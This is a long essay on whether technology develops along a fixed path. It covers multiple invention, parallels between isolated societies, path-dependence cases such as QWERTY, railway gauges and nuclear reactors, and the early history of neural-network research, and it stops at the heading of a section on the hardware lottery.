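Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) reaches a very different result. Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For each, he looked for anyone else who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt to build one, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He tried to exclude people who had copied someone else's work. He found a duplicate of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent) and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent). The rate varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and showed no clear change over time.

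Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a duplicate. In Potter's broadest category, a 1926 patent by Julius Lilienfeld duplicates the transistor that Bell Labs tried to patent in 1948, although Lilienfeld probably never built one. A dispute arose at the Patent Office only if two applicants tried to patent substantially the same invention within a much shorter period and someone noticed the overlap.

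The samples differ even more, since Potter studied inventions that changed history, whereas most patents and papers are of little consequence. Important problems attract more people, as Hill and Stein found with proteins. In their main data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one, and teams tended to work on proteins whose structures would predictably attract citations. Historians also search harder for the forgotten rivals of a famous inventor than for those of an obscure one, which probably raises Potter's figure somewhat.

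These rates affect how long the world would wait for an idea if its inventor gave up. Clancy supposes that a scientist abandons an idea and that each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance of someone else publishing it. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is still 54 to 67 per cent. If the idea is important enough for the annual chance to be 10 per cent, the chance that it remains unpublished falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not, and he thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

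Potter suspects that the risk of missing such ideas is small. His list includes some of them, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of duplication is still high. But the list could not include an invention that everybody missed, so it is poor evidence of how often people miss one.

### Societies that developed apart

Bell and Gray lived in the same country and could read the same journals, so societies that had no contact with each other are a better test of whether inventions arrive in a fixed order.

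Kelly thinks isolated civilisations developed technology in much the same order. He cites the archaeologist John Troeng, who catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. Kelly compared their order and found a correlation of 0.93 for three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. He and a librarian then listed 83 pre-industrial inventions that people made on more than one continent, and again found a similar order. Some inventions were also alike in detail. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo both used blowguns with poisoned darts, and held the tube the same way, with their hands close to the mouth and their elbows out. The AI start-up Mechanize has since used parallels between isolated civilisations to argue that the future of AI is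 fixed too.

Kelly's correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Troeng's list contains only innovations made in at least three regions, so it omits anything people invented in only one. The correlations can therefore show that shared inventions came in a similar order, but not that most inventions were shared. The sequences also were not all independent. Kelly's sequence runs from stone flakes through control of fire to sewing and figurines, and the first people to reach the Americas brought fire and stone tools with them.

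Some of the order also follows from what the inventions are. For example, nobody can weave cloth without thread. Kelly is more impressed by regularities that have no obvious reason, such as metalwork always coming after pottery. But people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there made pots. The order does hold for smelting ore, because smelting needs the kind of control over heat that potters acquire.

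The most famous divergence concerns the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen made wheeled toys, but before 1492 nobody in Mesoamerica or the Andes used wheels for transport. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a history textbook, explains that tools emerge from specific needs and that Mesoamerica had no large animals such as horses. That would explain the lack of ox-carts, but not why nobody built a handcart or a potter's wheel, which Kelly says archaeologists have not found in the Americas either. A determinist can reply that people in the Americas would eventually have developed these uses of the wheel, but nobody can test this because Europeans arrived first.

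Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *No True Scotland* that cases like this should count for more. He has collected examples of premodern societies whose technology took unexpected directions. Pacific navigators made stick charts as memory aids, and the city of Cahokia, near modern St Louis, dominated a complex hierarchical society without writing. He criticises people who dismiss such societies as not truly technological. If we define a civilisation as a society that developed certain technologies, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them.

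Heilbroner had a less arbitrary reason for leaving them out. In a later essay, which Maas quotes, he argued that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas cites a reply by the historian Peter Perdue, who objected to the assumption that real technological change began with the Industrial Revolution. Heilbroner may still be right that market competition makes technology more predictable. But anyone who excludes Cahokia on these grounds must also exclude Troeng's prehistoric sequences, which removes most of the evidence from isolated societies.

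Scientific communities have been partly isolated from each other a few times in modern history. In the First World War, scientists on each side largely lost access to the other's journals and conferences. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who compared paper titles and found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on that kind of problem. It is less clear whether either side missed the most important results.

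Wartime nuclear research, by contrast, converged. Kelly cites the historian Spencer Weart, who found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. But all six had started from the fission research published in 1939, so their agreement is good evidence about the next step from a given body of knowledge but much weaker evidence about how separate traditions would develop over centuries.

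### Writing, alphabets and knots

Whether two societies converged depends heavily on how generally one describes their inventions. A post on the Cosmos Institute's blog counts writing as a convergence, although Mesopotamian scribes wrote on clay, Egyptians on papyrus, the Chinese on bamboo and Mesoamericans on paper made from bark. Scholars generally accept that people invented writing independently at least three times, though some think the Egyptians got the idea from Mesopotamia. Nearly all alphabets, by contrast, descend from one script that speakers of a Semitic language developed in or near Egypt almost 4,000 years ago. Chinese scholars ran a large state for two millennia without an alphabet.

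The Inca are harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as writing. They relied on knotted cords called khipus to administer their state, according to Archaeology's *A Knotty Problem*. An Inca record-keeper could represent seven by tying a knot with seven turns, whereas nothing about the shape of the numeral 7 suggests seven of anything, according to the magazine Sapiens. If "writing" means marks that represent speech, most scholars would say that the Inca ran an empire without it, although some khipus may have recorded more than numbers. If it means any durable system of records, the Inca had writing and are another case of convergence.

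Kelly accepts a version of this point. He thinks that the electric light bulb was inevitable but that Edison's bamboo filament was not, and that ideas become less inevitable as they become more specific. This is reasonable, but it makes the general claim very easy to satisfy. Once people know that a current can make a wire glow, it's easy to predict that somebody will try to make a lamp. To test convergence fairly, someone would have to choose the description before looking at the record. A general description may also leave out the details people care about. Only two of Weart's six teams used the formula in their experiments, and one of those two made a bomb.

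### Inventions that came late

Inventions may not follow promptly once they become possible. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) argues that earlier societies could easily have made some inventions centuries sooner, but nobody had thought of them. His examples are wheelbarrows and spectacles, which he dates to the Middle Ages, and barbed wire and anaesthesia, from the mid-nineteenth century.

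The delay in adopting anaesthesia is partly documented, and a lack of the idea does not fully explain it. Humphry Davy wrote in 1800 that nitrous oxide seemed able to destroy pain and might be useful in surgery, and chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century. Yet surgeons still operated on conscious patients until after a public demonstration of ether in Boston in 1846. The flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733, is an even clearer example of a delayed invention. It let one weaver send the thread across a wide loom by pulling a cord, and it needed little more than wood and string, which weavers had had for thousands of years.

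An invention can come decades after its scientific basis, even when several people then make it at about the same time. The blog (Roughly) Daily relays a remark by the historian Joan Bromberg that the scientific and technological basis of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put it together in the 1950s. Einstein had described the underlying effect in 1917. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the maser in the Soviet Union at about the same time as Townes. A determinist can look for a prerequisite that was missing until then. Physicists who worked on radar during the Second World War came home with microwave equipment and the skill to use it, which their predecessors may have lacked.

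This reply is plausible for the maser. For the flying shuttle, it is hard to name anything that was missing except a reason to want one. If any late invention can be explained by a prerequisite that nobody has identified, the claim becomes untestable. But late inventions are stronger evidence against claims about timing than against claims about order. For example, the wheelbarrow may have been invented thousands of years after it became possible, but it still came after the wheel.

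### The knowledge behind an invention

Mokyr also objects to the inference from multiple discovery to inevitability. He separates three questions: whether people acquire the relevant knowledge of nature, whether anyone turns that knowledge into a technique, and whether a society then adopts the technique. Multiple discovery is evidence only about turning knowledge into a technique. If T is a technique and K is the knowledge behind it, then

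P(T) = P(T given K) × P(K) + P(T given no K) × P(no K).

When several people who share the same knowledge all invent the light bulb, we learn that the invention was likely given that knowledge, but not how likely anyone was to come to understand electricity in the first place. If a technique is impossible without certain knowledge, it can't be more likely than that knowledge. Some techniques are possible without understanding why they work. Doctors treated malaria with cinchona bark, for example, without knowing why it worked. But Mokyr thinks such techniques usually stop developing because nobody knows how to improve them.

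Mokyr therefore asks whether other civilisations would eventually have made light bulbs if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether we would have had them without Edison. He also thinks that without the West humanity would probably never have seen antibiotics or digital computers. There is little evidence either way, because Western science spread across the world before anyone could see what other traditions would have produced. Mokyr may be underrating how much they could have discovered in another thousand years.

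Mokyr is more convincing when he says that inevitability depends on the starting point. Otto's internal combustion engine of 1876 seems likely given the physics of the 1850s, but much less likely given only what Roger Bacon knew in the thirteenth century. Mokyr calculates that if each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all ten is only about 60 per cent. But this is the chance of completing the chain without a single miss. A society that misses a step in one generation can often take it in the next, or reach the same result some other way. Mokyr's figure is therefore strong evidence against a fixed timetable, but much weaker evidence against eventual arrival.

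The best-supported part of Heilbroner's argument is that inventions have prerequisites. As Mokyr says, people who did not understand electricity at all could not build generators, and archaeologists have found no society that smelted metal before it had fire. There is much less evidence that technology follows a single path, because different knowledge can lead to the same result. European navigators used Greek geometry and astronomy to find their latitude at sea, but Chinese navigators found theirs without either. Heilbroner himself quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying. He took it as a sign that inventions cluster for a reason, but it equally suggests that there was more than one way to achieve flight.

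Historical order can also make one invention seem to depend on another more strictly than it did. In Asterisk's *the universal tech tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes trying to chart all the major inventions and the connections between them. Such a chart records the links that inventors actually made, some of which may have had substitutes. Heilbroner put steam before hydroelectricity, which is the historical order. But Faraday did not need a steam engine to discover electromagnetic induction in 1831, and a waterwheel drove the mill in which John Wilkinson bored Watt's cylinders. In 1878 William Armstrong used water power to light a lamp in the gallery of his Northumberland house. Steam had helped to build the industrial economy that produced his dynamo, but an economy running on water might have been able to make one too.

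## How can early accidents settle which technology wins?

Quite different technologies can often do the same job. Some become more useful as more people use them, and then one that gets ahead early may win for that reason alone, even if a rival is better overall or would suit some customers better.

Cars are a possible example. In the 1890s people built them to run on steam, electricity or petrol. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur dates petrol's decisive lead in North America to 1896–98, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and their output widened the lead. Arthur thinks steam might have turned out better if engineers had developed it as thoroughly, but nobody can check this because they never did.

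### Why a lead can grow

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new adopter makes it more attractive to the next. This can happen because producers learn by doing. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time total output doubled. A design that sells early therefore gets cheaper sooner than its rivals.

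Users can also benefit from each other directly, since a telephone is useless to the only person who has one. Complementary equipment has a similar effect, because drivers want petrol stations and companies build them where there are drivers. A typist who has spent time learning one keyboard also has a reason to stay with it, as does a programmer who has learned to write AI software for one company's chips.

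An early accident helped settle the standard railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson knew a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from colliery tramways near Newcastle, and he used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, most engineers have favoured a wider gauge than Stephenson's. But trains can run onto a neighbouring company's track only if the gauges match, so new lines nearly always copied the lines they joined. Changing gauge gradually was impractical because new wheels had to fit old rails. Stephenson's gauge is now standard on more than half of the world's railway routes.

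Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because the best dam sites run out. Such technologies tend to share a market, and an early lead fades.

### A model of two competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the best-known account of how a lead becomes permanent. In its model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must immediately choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keep it. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B.

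Suppose that nA people have already adopted A and nB have adopted B, and that the technologies are worth the following amounts to the next adopter:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + nA | 6 + nB |
| Type S | 6 + nA | 10 + nB |

At first everyone takes their natural favourite. But type S adopters prefer A when 6 + nA is greater than 10 + nB, so A has to be more than 4 ahead. (If it is exactly 4 ahead, the two are worth the same to them, and we can assume they stick with B.) Once A is 5 ahead, both types choose it and its lead can only grow, which is called lock-in. B wins in the same way if it gets 5 ahead.

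The order in which adopters arrive can decide which technology wins. If five type R adopters arrive before five type S adopters, all ten take A, but if the type S adopters arrive first, all ten take B.

Before lock-in, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A's lead is *d*, its chance of winning is (5 + *d*)/10, and the average number of further adoptions before lock-in is (5 − *d*)(5 + *d*). At the start *d* is zero, so each technology wins half the time, after 25 adoptions on average. The first adoption changes the odds from 50:50 to 60:40, and a lead of 3 gives A an 80 per cent chance of winning.

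An observer who knew everyone's preferences could therefore predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. With constant returns, where the number of adopters doesn't affect a technology's value, each type of adopter would always choose the technology it preferred, and the market shares would approach half each for almost any order of arrival.

Arthur calls the events that decide the winner "historical small events", meaning events too small for the observer's model to include, such as whose old machine wears out first. Someone with unlimited knowledge might still predict the result, so path dependence is compatible with metaphysical determinism.

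The odds in the example are even because there are equal numbers of each type. If 60 per cent of adopters are type R, the general formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A an 88 per cent chance of winning. If 70 per cent are, the chance is almost 99 per cent. In this model, small events mainly decide contests between technologies that start out about equally popular.

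Neither technology in the example is better for everybody, so it is hard to call either outcome a mistake. But increasing returns can also produce a bad outcome without any accident. Puffert reproduces another of Arthur's cases, where all adopters have the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everybody chooses A because it is worth more at the time, so anyone who knew these numbers could have predicted the result. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it instead.

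The model simplifies by assuming that adopters cannot wait or look ahead, that nobody owns either technology, and that returns never stop rising. Arthur notes that if both technologies stop improving at some point, they can share the market. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared a market until the 1920s for a different reason. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton.

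### When early luck does not produce a monopoly

The mathematician George Pólya studied a gentler kind of feedback. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After two draws, the chance of having drawn two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two whites is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible split between red and white draws is equally likely.

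Red's share of the urn gradually settles, because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds many, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. A colour with 60 per cent of the balls gets, on average, 60 per cent of the additions, so its share tends neither to grow nor to shrink. One colour takes over only if the leading colour gets a larger share of the additions than it has of the balls. Lock-in to a single winner therefore requires strong feedback, though even weak feedback can make the final shares unpredictable.

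The social scientist Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, the property behind the story of a butterfly causing a hurricane. Pólya's urn shows the difference, because two urns that start with exactly the same balls can end up 20 per cent and 90 per cent red, depending on which balls people happen to draw.

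### The argument over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the most famous example of path dependence, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors found ways to avoid jamming altogether, and some rival machines had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

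Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and people adapted it to Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, which in turn gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Typists could not easily change their habits, but manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

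David thought the industry had standardised too early, and "on the *wrong* system". In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a keyboard layout designed for speed. David cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which typists' extra speed covered the cost of their retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious faults in the Navy's report and noted that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. They put more trust in a 1956 government trial, in which ten typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and the results did not justify the cost. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies they cited found an advantage of at most 2 to 6 per cent for Dvorak's keyboard. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Both figures are well below the 20 to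 40 per cent in the Apple advertisement that David quoted.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that typewriter makers competed hard and could have trained typists on other keyboards, so QWERTY probably won because it worked well. Puffert objects that they gave no evidence of manufacturers offering such training in the years when QWERTY took over. They also never addressed David's point that independent teachers were already teaching touch typing on QWERTY. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) finds that QWERTY and foreign relatives such as the French AZERTY were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their time. This would explain why Sholes and Remington chose the layout, but not why people still use it on machines without typebars.

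The critics were right that Dvorak's advantage had been greatly exaggerated. David's explanation of how QWERTY won remains plausible, though there is little direct evidence for it.

### Does it matter whether the outcome was a mistake?

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: history selects an outcome, but no inefficiency results. Driving on the left rather than the right is an example.
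- Second-degree: another outcome would have been better, but nobody could have known that in time, or switching would cost more than it is worth.
- Third-degree: people are stuck with an inferior technology even though they could switch to a better one at a cost worth paying.

They thought only third-degree path dependence would be a market failure, and nobody had demonstrated a case of it. Their reason was that someone can usually profit by preventing the mistake. In the example where everybody takes A, the owner of B could sell it below cost to the first adopters. After just over 20 adoptions, B would be worth more than an unused A, and the owner could raise the price. This is a good objection if somebody owns B and can foresee how much it will improve. But Stephenson's rivals did not own a railway gauge, and early railway builders could not foresee a continental network.

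David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that third-degree path dependence is rare almost by definition. If everyone knew they would gain from switching, even after paying all the costs, rational people would almost always switch. He added that these costs may themselves result from an earlier choice that people could have made differently, and that a path-dependent process can lock in the best available outcome as well as a poor one.

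David has the stronger argument on whether the technological future is fixed. History settled which side of the road people drive on, even though nobody is worse off for driving on the left. First-degree path dependence of this kind is enough to make an outcome contingent. The finding that Dvorak's keyboard is hardly faster makes QWERTY's win less regrettable, but it doesn't show that QWERTY had to win.

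The very small wagons that British railways used to haul coal are a better example of waste than the keyboard. Puffert describes research by the economic historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent, with a return to society of about 24 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from the small deliveries that another historian had cited in the wagons' defence.

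### Why most nuclear reactors use ordinary water

Most nuclear power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry heat away and to slow neutrons. This design may have become locked in partly for military reasons. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, while Britain and France built theirs with graphite and gas.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the success of light-water reactors to the US Navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover chose the design for submarines because they needed a compact reactor, and USS *Nautilus* went to sea with one in 1955. The first full-scale American civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a light-water reactor of about 60 megawatts. As Puffert summarises the argument, the American government cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear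 energy during the Cold War than about finding the most efficient design. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, which helped create a market.

Engineers had years of experience with light-water reactors by the time other designs were ready to compete. In 1969, France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and switched to light water. More than four-fifths of the power reactors operating today are light-water reactors.

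Cowan gave engineering reasons to think that another reactor design might have been better than light water if it had received as much development. That claim is much harder to establish than light water's head start. Britain persisted with gas cooling, and its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, did not supply electricity until 1983. The delay may reflect a weakness in gas cooling or only the way Britain pursued it. But Canada's heavy-water reactors have produced power for decades, so light water was not the only physically workable design.

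### Running the same market eight times

Historians of reactors and keyboards have only one history to study. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts got around this by creating several. In an experiment they published in 2006, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", in which visitors also saw how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero.

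The researchers measured a song's quality by how often people who saw no download counts chose it. In the eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than it was among those people, and the same song often did well in one world and badly in another. For example, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro was 26th of 48 in quality, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Both the gap in popularity and the variation between worlds were greater when the researchers also ranked the songs by downloads.

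Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, though a song among the top five in quality had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five in popularity. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

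This is the cleanest evidence that early accidents can change which product succeeds, because the eight worlds had the same songs and similar visitors. But choosing a free song is very different from choosing a reactor, since visitors could download as many songs as they liked and downloading a song didn't make it better. Stronger feedback would probably have made the early accidents matter more. In a real market, companies with money at stake would also have tried to influence the result.

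### Path dependence in what people invent

Accidents of adoption can also affect research, because companies tend to invent in fields they already know. Philippe Aghion and four other economists tested this in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). Using data that covered 80 countries and ran to 2005, they collected about 6,400 patents on "clean" car technology, such as electric and hybrid vehicles, and about 18,700 on "dirty" technology, meaning the internal combustion engine. They counted only inventions for which someone had sought protection in the United States, Europe and Japan, which excludes many trivial ones.

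Companies that had filed more clean patents went on to file more clean ones, and those with a history of dirty patents tended to keep filing dirty ones. What a company patented also depended on what other inventors were doing in the countries where its own inventors worked.

The economists then compared companies that faced different fuel prices because they sold in different countries. Companies facing 10 per cent higher fuel prices tended to have about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. This supports the theory of directed technical change, which holds that prices, market size and policy influence which kinds of invention people pursue. In a simulation where fuel prices rose 40 per cent from their 2005 level, the accumulated stock of clean inventions overtook the dirty stock after about 15 years.

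The comparison is weaker evidence than the music experiment because nobody assigned fuel prices to companies at random. Patents also measure inventions rather than cars on the road. Still, the results suggest that path dependence can eventually help those who want to change direction. A company with a history in combustion engines is slow to switch, but once it has built up clean inventions, they make it more likely to produce more.

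### When is it easiest to choose?

The historian Thomas Hughes, who compared the electricity supply of Chicago, Berlin and London, used the term "technological momentum" to describe how large systems become harder to steer as they grow. A young system is relatively open to influence from society. As it matures, it acquires factories, trained specialists, suppliers and investors with an interest in keeping it going, and it influences society more.

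Hughes introduced the idea of momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, the company BASF learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen with nitrogen at high pressure. The war greatly expanded this work, and afterwards the company needed new uses for its engineers and equipment. It went on to make methanol and then, as part of the larger firm IG Farben, petrol from coal. Cheap oil and the Depression made the petrol uncompetitive, but in December 1933 the firm got the Nazi government to guarantee the petrol's price. Hughes thought the firm's commitment to this technology helped draw it into cooperation with the regime. Momentum in this sense is strong but not irresistible, since the project needed a government to rescue it.

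In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that follows from this. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars early in the twentieth century, which considered the worst problem to be the dust they raised from the roads.

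The numerical example with equal numbers of types R and S shows how quickly the cost of steering adopters towards one technology can rise. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a government that favoured B could subsidise it by 5 per adopter. Even type R adopters would then choose B, and it would be locked in after five adoptions, at a total cost of 25. If the government waits until A is 20 adopters ahead, it has to pay each adopter more than 16 to attract even type S, and more than 24 to attract type R. However, a government that acts at the start may be wrong about which technology is better.

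David concluded from this that governments should try to delay a market's commitment to one technology until people have learned more about the alternatives, rather than choose the winning technology themselves. The drawback is that people must do without a common standard while they wait. Collingridge similarly preferred technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly.

Collingridge's dilemma explains why choosing well is difficult, but people can also see a danger in time and fail to act. When American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and others warned publicly that it would poison people. Few cars depended on it yet, so a ban would have been far cheaper than it was fifty years later. But the companies had a commercial interest in lead and the influence to defend it.

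### How different could technology have been?

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy draws on this kind of evidence to ask how technology would develop if history ran again. He starts with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked the same question about life in 1989 and thought that the smallest early change would lead to a radically different result. Clancy concludes that path dependence in technology is probably strong, but limited.

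His case for strong path dependence starts from the number of possible technologies. Many inventions combine existing parts, and the number of combinations grows very fast as parts are added. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Inventors have explored these possibilities rather haphazardly, and a few of the options they find get an early lead and keep it, often for accidental reasons.

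But most combinations are probably useless. If only a few kinds of technology work well, separate histories could arrive at them by different routes. Science may have the same effect, because people can discover the same regularity in nature in more than one way. Inventors can also consider distant possibilities before building anything, which biological evolution cannot do. Clancy therefore expects the timing, sequence and details of technologies to vary a lot between histories, while the major technological paradigms would tend to appear eventually.

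Path dependence is well supported, though not proven, as a claim about a technology's form, but much less so as a claim about whether people would have invented it at all. The railway case shows that gauges competed, but not that railways might never have been built. QWERTY could have lost to another keyboard, but offices would probably have bought typewriters anyway. A technology's form still matters, as the choice between petrol and electric cars has affected the air and the climate for more than a century.

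Path dependence is also less encouraging than it might seem for people who hope to direct technology, because it shows that an outcome was open but not that anyone controlled it. Rickover chose a reactor for submarines, and his choice influenced which type of reactor much of the world later used for nuclear power. Remington's engineers, as David points out, did not foresee manuals for touch typing. Rickover and the engineers chose deliberately and for sensible reasons, but they were trying to power submarines and reduce typewriter jams, not set standards for later generations.

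## Could AI research have taken another course?

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units. Engineers show a network examples rather than writing rules for it, and a training procedure changes the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the answers improve. From the late 1960s to the 1980s, however, most AI researchers considered this approach a dead end and preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a computer to reason with.

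If researchers abandoned a good idea for nearly twenty years, AI might have arrived much earlier or developed differently had they kept working on it. But they later returned to it, so the interruption may have mattered less in the long run than it seemed to at the time.

### The perceptron controversy

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a neural network that could learn to recognise letters. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. The perceptron had a single layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in the book *Perceptrons* (1969) that networks of this kind have serious limits. For example, if each unit receives input from only a small part of a picture, the network cannot always determine whether a shape is in one piece, a task that an ordinary computer program can do easily.

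Networks with more layers can overcome these limits, but nobody then knew a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote little about such networks beyond an "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would be "sterile". Many researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that the approach was hopeless. Papert (1988) complained that he appeared in the standard history as a character in a fairy tale, and that AI researchers had read far too much into the proofs.

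The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that neural network research was struggling before the book came out. Bernard Widrow, another pioneer, had moved into signal processing. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had switched to robotics after its money ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on, but the naval office mostly made small grants of around $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, could spend millions but had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

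ARPA's money gave symbolic researchers the best access to computers, which helped them get results, and the results helped them get more money. This looks like increasing returns in a research field. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the verdict against neural networks was a product of symbolic AI's rise as an institution, because the evidence was open to several readings. He is convincing on the proofs, which didn't require anyone to give up on networks with more layers. It is less clear that more money would have rescued Rosenblatt's research. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the hardware of the time was inadequate and a large machine would have been pointless.

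### The repeated invention of backpropagation

To train a network with several layers, one has to work out how much each hidden unit, meaning a unit between the input and the output, contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation does this by starting with the error at the output and passing it backwards through the connections. For a common type of unit, whose output *o* lies between 0 and 1, the error signal is

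δ = o(1 − o) × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …),

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the error signals of the units it feeds, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the connections to them. Suppose a hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds two units through weights of 2 and −1, and their error signals are 0.1 and 0.3. Its own signal is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.025. The minus sign means that the network would do slightly better if this unit's output were lower, so the procedure adjusts the weights leading into it.

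Researchers invented backpropagation several times. Control engineers used similar mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s, and a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the general technique in 1970. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed it in the early 1970s with neural networks in mind. In the 1980s David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the team of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams arrived at it, apparently independently. The team's work, published in 1986, persuaded other researchers of the method's value.

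Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule, which every calculus student learns, so somebody would probably have thought of it eventually. Persuading others to use it was harder. Werbos told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 without success. Minsky remembered the idea and said he had not considered it practical. Werbos instead applied it to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis, and Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until after his own team had published.

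Papert told Olazaran that the experiments of 1986 were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Both may be right, if the computers of that period could demonstrate the method but not do anything useful with it.

### The hardware lottery

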